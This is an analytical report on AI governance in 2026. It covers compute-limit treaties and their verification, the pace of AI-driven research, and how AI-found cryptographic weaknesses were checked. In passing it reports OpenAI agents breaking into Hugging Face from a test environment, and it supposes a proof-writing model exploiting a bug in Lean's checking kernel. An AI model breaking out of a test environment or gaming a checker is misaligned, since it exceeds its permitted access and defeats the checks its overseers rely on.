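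*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 technical methods of control by how ready they are for use. Cloud companies already record who rents their chips and for how long. Power meters can reveal heavy computing, although they cannot distinguish AI training from climate modelling. In one set of tests, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

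The methods a treaty needs most are the least developed. One is a meter inside each chip that counts operations and cannot be altered by the owner. H100 chips already have counters, but these were designed for finding faults, and an owner could probably tamper with them. Another is cryptographic proof of training, which would let a developer show how it trained a model without revealing its secrets. Ansari cites an estimate that secure chip controls would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Until then, a treaty would depend on people and cameras in data centres, or on switching the chips off.

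Ansari argues that these controls need only reveal tampering, not prevent it, as nuclear inspectors' seals do. This standard is reasonable when inspectors have time to respond, but much less reassuring if someone could break a seal and finish a dangerous training run within hours.

### Why a fixed limit wears away

Even perfect meters would not solve another problem, which is that developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing. Suppose that efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years, a training run of *C* operations achieves what *C* × *g*ᵗ operations would have achieved at the start. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues put the improvement at about sixfold a year. After two years a run at the treaty's limit would therefore be worth

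10²⁴ × 6² = 3.6 × 10²⁵

operations at the starting level of efficiency. To keep the permitted level of ability constant, the limit would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10²². After a little more than two and a half years, a run of just 10²² operations would match what 10²⁴ achieved at the start. The treaty would not require anyone to report that run, and 16 H100s could complete it in about a week.

Scher and colleagues recognise the problem but assume an improvement of only threefold a year, which would stretch those two and a half years to just over four. They also note that progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computing needed about sevenfold.

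Evidence from Anthropic suggests the problem is serious. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in models' abilities. He reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates of their training compute have usually been too high. Inspectors would therefore need the companies' own records. Ansari mentions a proposal to raise the threshold for extra duties under the European Union's AI Act from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, which by Kaplan's account would exclude most of the 2026 Claude models. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so limiting it would probably slow progress even if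 it could not stop it.

The draft would counter this erosion mainly by banning research into efficiency. The treaty's staff would also test models trained under supervision to see whether the same amount of computing was producing more capable models. They could immediately lower the limits for 30 days while the Council decided whether to keep the change. The sixfold figure comes from an open and very well-funded field, so a ban that most researchers obeyed would probably slow the improvement greatly.

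Such a ban relies on human expertise being scarce. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to building frontier models. Governments could plausibly keep track of that many people. But AI agents can already complete many short research tasks. If a few people with existing models can do the work of a large laboratory, inspectors who interview known experts will miss much of that work. They would then have to monitor how people use AI as well as how they train it, which Scher and colleagues say would be more invasive and might be impossible. Models are still poor at discovering new training techniques, so small groups can't yet replace a large laboratory, but the draft becomes harder to enforce as models improve.

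Technical advances have weakened treaty limits before. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's new armoured warships to 10,000 tons. German designers saved weight with welded hulls and diesel engines, which let them fit much larger guns than other navies' cruisers carried, though the ships also exceeded the limit. This took about a decade and produced three ships. The problem would be far more severe in AI, where a limit could become mostly ineffective within two years and the improvements can spread through published papers.

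### Secret projects and the power of the enforcers

Many critics of the American bill worry that the United States would stop while China continued. RedState's *Sanders’ Gift to Beijing* (2026) quotes Daniel Castro, president of a technology think tank, who expects this outcome. It also quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who often criticises the industry but considers a permanent ban by one country too broad.

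Scher and colleagues largely agree with them, estimating in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The bill does tell the government to seek international agreements and to use export controls against foreign projects, but by stopping first, the United States would give up much of what it could offer China in return for stopping too.

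Under a joint ban, each side would still fear that the other was cheating. The temptation to cheat depends on what governments believe. If both think that superintelligence would escape control and kill everyone, neither has a reason to start a secret project, and each mainly needs reassurance that the other understands the danger. If one of them thinks it could stay in control, it might cheat in the hope of lasting dominance. Better inspections would help in either case, but they could not deter a government that thought dominance was worth the risk of getting caught. Scher and colleagues therefore need to persuade leaders of the danger before their treaty can work.

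Countries outside the Council could object for a different reason, because the treaty would give the United States and China power over them. The two could amend it for everyone if they agreed with each other. Members would need special permission to sell outsiders AI chips, or any chip at least as advanced as the "28-nanometre" generation, which dates from about 2011. Much of modern electronics depends on such chips. A country that refused to join would need permission from a body controlled by Washington and Beijing to buy the processors in ordinary phones. Allied governments complained in June when an American order cut off two AI models, and control over chip sales would be a far greater power.

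Scher and colleagues reply that having no treaty would be worse. A private company might build a superintelligence that obeyed the company, which could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. This is a good reply if superintelligence is near. If it is decades away, the treaty would create monitoring and enforcement powers immediately to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen. Narrow rules and public reporting could limit the abuse of those powers, but a government that wanted to watch its scientists for other reasons could still use the treaty as an excuse.

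### Threats and promises instead of a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Meta propose that rival states could restrain each other without a treaty, by threatening sabotage. If one state tried to gain dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would disrupt the project, first by covert hacking and ultimately by attacking its data centres. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

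Threatening sabotage requires neither a common inspectorate nor agreement on every definition. But while a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone would notice, a saboteur has to act before its rival succeeds, so it must recognise the decisive project in time and do more than delay it. As training becomes more efficient, the targets become smaller and easier to hide. A government might also mistake an ordinary data centre for a bid for dominance, attack it, and start the war it was trying to prevent. The draft treaty allows similar attacks but provides for inspections and negotiations first.

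In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) look for ways to make such attacks less tempting. The United States would try to convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. It might make public promises that would be embarrassing to break, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that guide its models' behaviour, or change who can authorise military action.

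But a government planning to dominate its rivals would make the same promises. A promise is therefore convincing only if even an aggressive government would lose more than it gained by breaking it, and superintelligence could make the gain enormous. Leaders also change, and the current ones may want different things once they have overwhelming power. Patell and Guest admit that in the hardest case, where everyone is certain that the United States will get this power, promises alone would probably not be enough.

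Real governments are much less certain. Suppose a rival sees a 30% chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, and a 50% chance that it would then use that advantage to destroy the rival's government, for an overall risk of 15%. If an American promise of restraint lowered the second figure to 20%, the overall risk would fall to 6%, which might be too low for the rival to risk a war. The promise would also only need to hold until the rival caught up or found another defence.

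Restraint could begin without China's consent and would not require searching for hidden chips. But it addresses only the danger that a state will misuse an AI system it controls. A government that sincerely promised never to attack anyone could still build a system it could not stop.

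## How fast institutions would have to adapt

Treaties and inspection systems take years to arrange, and forecasters disagree about how much AI will change the world in that time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, both of the research institute Forethought, argue that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades, as those of electricity did.

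### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the years since 1925 running ten times as fast. About 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban missile crisis, which lasted 13 days in 1962, would take

13 × 24 ÷ 10 ≈ 31 hours.

President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

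If human thought sped up along with technology, nothing important would change. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human thought to lag, so they also imagine technology advancing at its historical pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The Cuban example is slightly misleading, because Soviet ships would still have needed days to cross the Atlantic even if research had been faster. Faster research would mainly have made new dangers more frequent, so that officials faced a decade's worth of new weapons every year. An individual crisis gets shorter only if the technology involved acts faster, as AI agents do in computer networks.

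The argument for the tenfold pace starts from the growth of research effort, which for humans is about 4% a year. The computing power available for running AI models has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of running a model of a given ability has been falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends could multiply the number of AI "researchers" by 25 each year, a growth rate of 2,400%, or 600 times the human rate. This growth matters little while AI does a small part of the world's research, but it would account for most of the growth in total research effort once AI contributed as much as humans. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably reach that point within two decades.

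Ten times the progress takes much more than ten times the effort, because researchers duplicate one another's work and the easy discoveries come first. Economists often describe this with an equation such as

*g* = *c* × *R*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>−β</sup>

where *g* is the growth rate of technology, *R* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology already reached and *c* is a constant. Duplication makes λ less than 1, and the growing difficulty of discovery makes β positive. If λ were one half, for example, a tenfold rise in *g* would require a hundredfold rise in *R*, even before discoveries became harder.

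Using a model of this kind, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches human effort. Over ten years, it would grow nearly 10-million-fold, about a thousand times more than required.

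The margin is less comfortable than it looks because it depends on extra thinking making up for a shortage of experiments. Nobody can learn a drug's five-year effects in a week by thinking harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. There is some evidence for this. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that laboratories in which AI runs the chemistry have discovered materials more than ten times as fast.

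They also point out that their forecast concerns average progress, so it could come true with no progress in medicine if mathematics and computing advanced enough. But a century of progress mostly in theorems and software would test governments differently from the last century's, which included antibiotics, jet aircraft and the atomic bomb.

### Why use lags behind invention

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages: inventing AI methods, developing products, people deciding to adopt them, and their spread through society. A delay at any stage holds back the economic effect. Electricity, for example, barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned whole buildings around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

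Safety concerns also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Newer methods can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One input used to develop it was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in tests it was partly recognising cases that doctors had already found.

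The UN panel draws nearly the opposite lesson from the history of adoption. Electricity took decades to reach most households, and the internet took about 15 years after the World Wide Web appeared to reach a billion users, while ChatGPT reached 100 million in two months. This comparison isn't quite fair, because it uses a different yardstick for each technology, and people could use ChatGPT over existing internet connections. But conversational AI still reached a billion users about four times as fast as the internet did. More than a billion people were using it every week by mid-2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's release.

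However, many of those people may use it only briefly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. That range equals the share of hours multiplied by a 25% gain for each hour of use, so it is a rough estimate of what AI might have added rather than something economists saw in national accounts. The share of hours has probably risen since 2024, when AI agents were much less useful.

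### What AI has done for AI research

MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast is most likely to hold in AI research, because most experiments in the field run on computers. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. About 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time, but people were still involved in every area of research that Anthropic measured.

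METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data to find out whether the company's use of AI had sped up its progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI but considered that figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The scores cover tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

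Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. Those using its best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence, but even if the staff were right, the company as a whole could be going only twice as fast. Suppose that it does 52% of its work 12 times as fast and the rest at the old speed. Its overall speed-up is then

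1 ÷ (0.48 + 0.52 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.9.

If AI did its 52% of the work instantly, the company's speedup would rise only to about 2.1 times, because the other 48% would take just as long as before. This illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about bottlenecks. But if AI could speed up 90% of the work 12-fold, the company would work 5.7 times as fast. The speedup therefore depends heavily on whether AI can take over the remaining tasks.

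In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that agents could not yet do so. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, six days, and $3,000 to spend on running the AI model, then asked the papers' human authors to review the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the human reviewers firmly rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half the money. When AI reviewers found faults in the research design, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on.

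Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The agents also used Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have overtaken. But the results agree with METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models by itself. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish endorsed that conclusion in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

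Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is more impressed by the direction of change. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times.

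A doubling at one company is still far from a tenfold acceleration of technology in general, but it makes the idea that AI can speed up its own development harder to dismiss. Kapoor and Narayanan now take that possibility seriously. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They still think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on those abilities.

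Kapoor and colleagues also want to remove some of the bottlenecks. If AI finds promising drugs faster than clinical trials can test them, they ask whether regulators could speed up trials, for instance by simulating some of them. This is sensible, but it means that the delays behind their forecast depend partly on policy. Governments that followed their advice would get the benefits sooner and have less time to prepare for the side effects.

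### Invention, use and harm

Harm from AI can spread much faster than ordinary use, because an attacker who wants to use a model like Mythos doesn't have to retrain a workforce or wait for a regulator's approval. Harm can also occur before deployment. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, not from a product in customers' hands. Both points count against Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 argument that the risks of AI, like its benefits, come mainly from deployment, so how fast developers improve their methods does not directly matter.

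An institution has to keep up with invention, use or harm, depending on its job:

| | What mainly sets the pace | Who has to keep up |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | research effort and computing power | bodies that test new models or check limits on training |
| Use | habits, costs, organisation and law | regulators of products, employment and professions |
| Harm | the fastest attacker or runaway agent, and the state of defences | security agencies, emergency services and crisis channels |

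A medicines regulator is in a fairly strong position because companies cannot sell drugs until it approves them. If AI produced ten times as many candidate drugs, the regulator would keep control, but its queue would be long and patients would suffer from the delay. A cybersecurity agency cannot make attackers wait, so a slow response allows more damage.

Institutions can sometimes limit fast-moving harm with rules they have had time to deliberate over in advance. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, too quickly for any committee to meet and respond. Automated trading probably contributed. Regulators afterwards expanded the use of circuit breakers, which automatically pause trading when prices move too far. But the regulators could learn from a crash that did little lasting damage, and the trading took place on exchanges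 they could halt. Nobody has an equivalent way to stop copies of an AI agent running on unknown computers.

Governments can also move quickly without an automatic rule. The June order against Anthropic took effect within hours, but the US Commerce Department then needed more than two weeks to settle the terms on which both models could return.

This is why MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to settle some questions early. Officials and company heads usually stay in post for years, so those in charge when AI progress speeds up may have been chosen for other reasons. Some agreements also get harder to reach with time. While neither knows which will lead, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the eventual power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them, but once one had won, it would have no reason to share.

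They also suggest agreeing on a trigger point that would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI automating 50% of the work of machine learning researchers. The wording would matter a lot, because a company could choose the count that suited it. According to Anthropic's figures, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August, but led or collaborated closely with people on more than 90%.

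Even a written threshold may not settle much. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold that its own safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration".

### Preparing for shocks

Narayanan and Kapoor's main recommendation is resilience, which the legal scholars they follow define as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". A resilient society prepares in advance to limit the damage from accidents and attacks, without having to predict each one. Many of the measures they propose would be useful however fast AI develops:

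- early-warning systems and compulsory reporting of serious incidents
- protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers
- more technical expertise in government
- help for defenders, such as software developers, to adopt AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse would probably support most of this list. They complain that civil servants in sensitive posts often cannot use the AI models available to everyone else, which leaves governments at a growing disadvantage.

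They would find it harder to accept Narayanan and Kapoor's opposition to restricting who can build or obtain powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such restrictions are hard to enforce and concentrate the technology in a few companies, so one leak or failure could do enormous damage. The two would cautiously promote competition and open models, though they admit this could make a superintelligence harder to control.

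Project Glasswing let defenders use Mythos for repairs while it was closed to the public, which suggests that resilience sometimes depends on restricting access. To be useful, the restriction only had to outlast the repairs. If Chinese developers with freely available models are about six months behind, defenders have roughly that long to finish the repairs.

Resilience also relies on people being able to recover and learn from a disaster. This is a reasonable assumption for most cyberattacks, but it would fail if people permanently lost control of a superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that they think this outcome is unlikely and that measures against it could make ordinary risks worse, but then the case for their policy depends on how accurate their forecast is.

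### What would favour either forecast

Repeating METR's study would be one of the best tests. If the speed-up at Anthropic rose from about twofold to four- or fivefold over the next year, the bottlenecks inside laboratories would look weak. If it stayed near twofold while AI led a growing share of the work, Narayanan and Kapoor's case would be stronger. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests of open-ended research with newer models, and if one of those models produced a paper that expert reviewers wanted to accept, that would count against their view.

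The length of the tasks AI can complete is a less reliable guide. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, could complete programming tasks that take a person 12 hours. The UN panel cites a finding that this length doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, AI would reach tasks that take a working month, or about 160 hours, after nearly four more doublings, which would take 15 to 26 months. That is somewhat sooner than MacAskill and Moorhouse projected in 2025. But METR's range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, and METR's test tasks are much tidier than most real work.

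Developers do not agree on how to measure progress. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies compare models by how well they predict text after the first stage of training, measured as a "loss" that falls as prediction improves. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that later training can greatly improve a model without changing this number. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137, so a limit based on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o1.

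Evidence from outside the AI industry would be a better test of whether AI will bring a century of technological progress in a decade. If new materials and medicines began to reach factories and patients several times as fast as before, that would support MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor's would gain support if AI kept improving for years while the share of working hours spent using it and its effect on productivity rose slowly.

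Narayanan and Kapoor have also made two predictions that could prove them wrong sooner. They expect that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that AI is more persuasive than expert humans, which casts some doubt on the second prediction, though persuading people to act against their own interests is harder.

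None of these observations measures harm directly. A cybersecurity agency may find it most useful to compare how quickly attackers exploit a newly discovered flaw with how quickly most users install the fix. Attackers could be faster even if AI took 40 years to show up in the productivity statistics.

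## How experts checked an AI's discoveries in cryptography

In July and November 2026, Anthropic published weaknesses in encryption mathematics that its models had found and human experts had missed. Cryptographers could still work out whether the results were right and whether anyone's secrets were in danger.

### Why states share encryption standards

Governments use encryption to hide state secrets, and banks, hospitals and messaging apps use it to protect people's data. Two computers can read each other's encrypted messages only if both use the same method, so a bank in Brazil and a customer's phone in Germany need a common standard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes many of the most important standards. Governments also depend on digital signatures, which show who issued an electronic document and whether anyone has altered it. Biometric Update's *NIST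 plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* gives the example of digital passports, which criminals could forge if they broke the signature method.

A flaw in a shared standard affects everyone who uses it, so NIST holds public contests in which anyone can propose or attack a method. Nobody has proved that the mathematical problems behind these methods are hard. People trust a method mainly because skilled attackers have spent years failing to break it, and that record is less reassuring if AI becomes a better attacker than they were.

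Public scrutiny also helps other countries accept American standards. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in one of these standards, and NIST withdrew it the next year.

NIST is now replacing the cryptographic methods that a large quantum computer could break. Quantum computers use the behaviour of subatomic particles to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary machines. Existing ones are far too small to threaten encryption, but a spy can record messages today and decrypt them when larger ones are built. In August 2024 NIST published its first "post-quantum" standards, including ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces signatures. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) notes that Chrome and Safari already support ML-KEM and that Signal and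 iMessage use it.

### The attack on HAWK

NIST also wanted a wider choice of post-quantum signatures and asked for proposals in 2022. One proposal, HAWK, came from an international team that included researchers at Leiden University. It was among nine candidates still under consideration in May 2026, according to The Quantum Insider's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Signature Algorithms to Third Round* (2026).

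HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview found a better way to attack it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The one researcher who worked with the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly advised on organising the project.

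Experts had believed that recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK would take about 2⁶⁴ steps. The new attack needed about 2³⁸, or 67 million times fewer. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but the designers would have had to double the key size to restore the security they had promised, which would have removed much of HAWK's appeal.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, as Coin Insider's *CIRG Launch Sparks AI Cryptography Speculation* reports. No working system used HAWK, so nobody had to replace it.

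The attack was easy to check because it ran on a computer. A sceptic could create a key, give the program only the public part, and see whether it recovered the secret part. This test does not require understanding why the attack works.

Human researchers had already eliminated other candidates in the same way. In 2022 two mathematicians in Belgium broke SIKE, another candidate, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. What happened to HAWK was therefore normal for a NIST contest, except that a model did most of the work, under a supervisor from outside the field.

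On the same day, Anthropic announced another result that was much harder to check. It was an attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher, that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best attack of its type. The improved attack is still far too demanding to run, so nobody could test it that way. Mythos found it in about a week. Two Anthropic researchers, neither a cryptographer, then took nearly a month to become confident it was correct. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), called the two findings "very different in quality".

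Checking a discovery can therefore take longer than making it. Anthropic expects this to become a common problem, with models producing results faster than human researchers can check them.

### How Lean checks a proof

Checking is usually much easier when there is a definite procedure for it. It takes a while to work out by hand which two numbers multiply to give 8,051, but anyone can quickly confirm that 83 × 97 does. Proofs can be similar. If a proof has 20 steps and there are ten plausible moves at each one, someone searching blindly faces 10²⁰ possible sequences, while someone checking the finished proof has only 20 steps to follow. (Whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve is the P versus NP question, which was still open in early December 2026.)

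Proofs written for people skip steps that look obvious, which can hide mistakes. In April 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen published what seemed to be a quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind ML-KEM. The paper was so dense that few people could follow it, and two researchers needed eight days to find an error, which Chen could not repair. Schneier on Security's *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024) still predicted that the failed attempt would stimulate research.

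Lean, the language in which Anthropic's model also wrote its proof of the Riemann hypothesis, does not allow such gaps. The author writes the definitions, theorem and proof as a computer program that includes every step, "no matter how trivial", as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* puts it. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules.

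Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it equals *k* + *k* for some whole number *k*. If *a* = *k* + *k* and *b* = *m* + *m*, then

*a* + *b* = (*k* + *m*) + (*k* + *m*),

which is also even. Most readers would accept this at once, but the kernel would reject it unless the proof also cited the rules that let us rearrange a sum. The kernel applies the same rules to a proof of any length, whether a person or an AI wrote it. People still have to trust the kernel itself. A model trained to get its proofs accepted might learn to exploit a bug in it, so it is sensible to run an important proof through a second kernel that someone else has written.

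### The lattice results of November

A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners of the squares on graph paper but in hundreds of dimensions. Some lattice problems, such as finding the grid point closest to a given position, seem hard even for quantum computers. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use "structured" lattices, whose extra algebraic patterns make them more efficient. Unstructured lattices are less efficient but may offer an attacker less to exploit.

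On 16 November Anthropic sent several cryptographers results that an unreleased Claude model had found, and on 30 November it published the results in four papers. One paper contained a new quantum algorithm for certain problems about structured lattices, and the other three strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that Anthropic also released Lean versions of the main claims.

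Nobody could test the algorithm by running it, because no quantum computer is nearly big enough. The Lean proofs let outsiders accept the mathematics without that test, but someone still had to work out what the algorithm meant for real encryption.

A new panel of 21 researchers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), took on that job. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published the same day as the papers, concluded that the algorithm would need vastly more computation than known attacks, which are already impractical. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few for it to break the weakest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

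The algorithm is faster than older ones only on problems much larger than those in real use. As an invented example, suppose an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps, where *n* is the size of the problem, and a new one takes 2<sup>*m*</sup> steps, where *m* = 100 × (log₂ *n*)². When *n* is 256, the old attack takes 2²⁵⁶ steps and the new one takes 2⁶⁴⁰⁰, so the new attack is useless. When *n* is 65,536, the new attack is faster, taking 2²⁵⁶⁰⁰ steps instead of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the relevant size at 256 and gain security by using more components of that size.

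CIRG used AI models to help estimate how much computation the attack would need. Although this meant checking an AI's discovery with AI, the estimate was so far from what a real machine could do that even a big error would not have changed the conclusion. If the estimate had been close to that limit, people would have needed to check it much more carefully.

Some of the panel's members had a professional interest in the answer. Vadim Lyubashevsky works for IBM, which developed the algorithms behind both standards, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. However, other experts could examine the same papers, and the panel was not especially lenient towards the standards. It expected someone to improve the attack soon, and urged NIST to standardise methods based on different mathematics even if they were less efficient. The panel's status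 was a greater weakness, because its website did not explain how it would choose cases or whether it had any formal authority, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Not An Anthropic Group'*.

The two weeks of private review also allowed rumours to spread. Elon Musk wrote that he had heard a leading laboratory had cracked RSA, the older method that secures much of online banking (Metz, *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*). Anthropic's share price rose 15% amid the speculation. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked why the company had permitted an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left people like him to reassure the public (The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026)). Outsiders needed some time to confirm that the result was harmless in practice, but Anthropic could then have announced that no deployed system was at risk, without revealing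 any mathematics.

### What a checked proof leaves open

Lean checks that a proof establishes the theorem as written, but people have to decide whether that is the theorem they care about. If someone accidentally defined "even" so that every number qualified, Lean would accept a proof that 7 is even. Reading the definitions is much less work than reading the whole proof, but for lattices it takes an expert. The theorem may also cover less than the paper. The blog Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reports, citing a document in Anthropic's own repository, that the formal check does not establish every published claim.

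Mathematics does not settle policy either. Ryan advised people who already use the standards to do nothing for now, because a rushed change of keys could cause a mistake more dangerous than the attack. CIRG wanted users to choose the highest security level their systems could support and to combine methods with different mathematical foundations. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to keep to its existing timetable, which ends in 2035. None of them disputed the theorem, but their advice depends on how they weigh the drawbacks of changing systems against a risk that nobody can calculate.

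Anthropic also tried to extend the algorithm into a practical attack and failed. This failure is encouraging, but it does not prove that no such attack exists, so there is no proof for Lean to check. Its value as evidence depends on how hard the company tried. Chris Peikert, a member of CIRG, wants AI companies to report failed attacks as well as successful ones and to give academic cryptographers access to their best models, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). If companies did this, years of failed attacks by AI could become the main reason to trust a standard, as years of failed human attacks are now.

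The public cannot check a discovery that stays secret. On 2 December the NSA and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting encryption now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA separately warned of a "significant threat" to sensitive information. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* quotes a security researcher, Steve Povolny, who thinks the two statements are compatible because the NSA meant attackers who store messages to decrypt later. Britain's cyber agency said the discoveries were separate from the lattice papers, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The next day NIST reaffirmed its confidence in the post-quantum standards and promised a faster timetable for retiring the old ones, but it gave no dates, and outsiders cannot tell how much faster the timetable needs to be.

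Governments kept secrets of this kind long before AI. IBM designed the US Data Encryption Standard in the 1970s in consultation with the NSA, and critics suspected the agency of planting a weakness. Around 1990, two Israeli researchers published a powerful new method of attack and found that the standard resisted it surprisingly well. IBM then disclosed that its designers had known about the method since 1974 and had kept quiet at the NSA's request. For over 15 years, outsiders could not tell that this secret knowledge had made the standard stronger.

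An AI company could prove it had a working attack without revealing the method, for instance by decrypting a message chosen by an independent panel. That would show the danger was real, but not how many other systems were vulnerable or whether the government's response was adequate.

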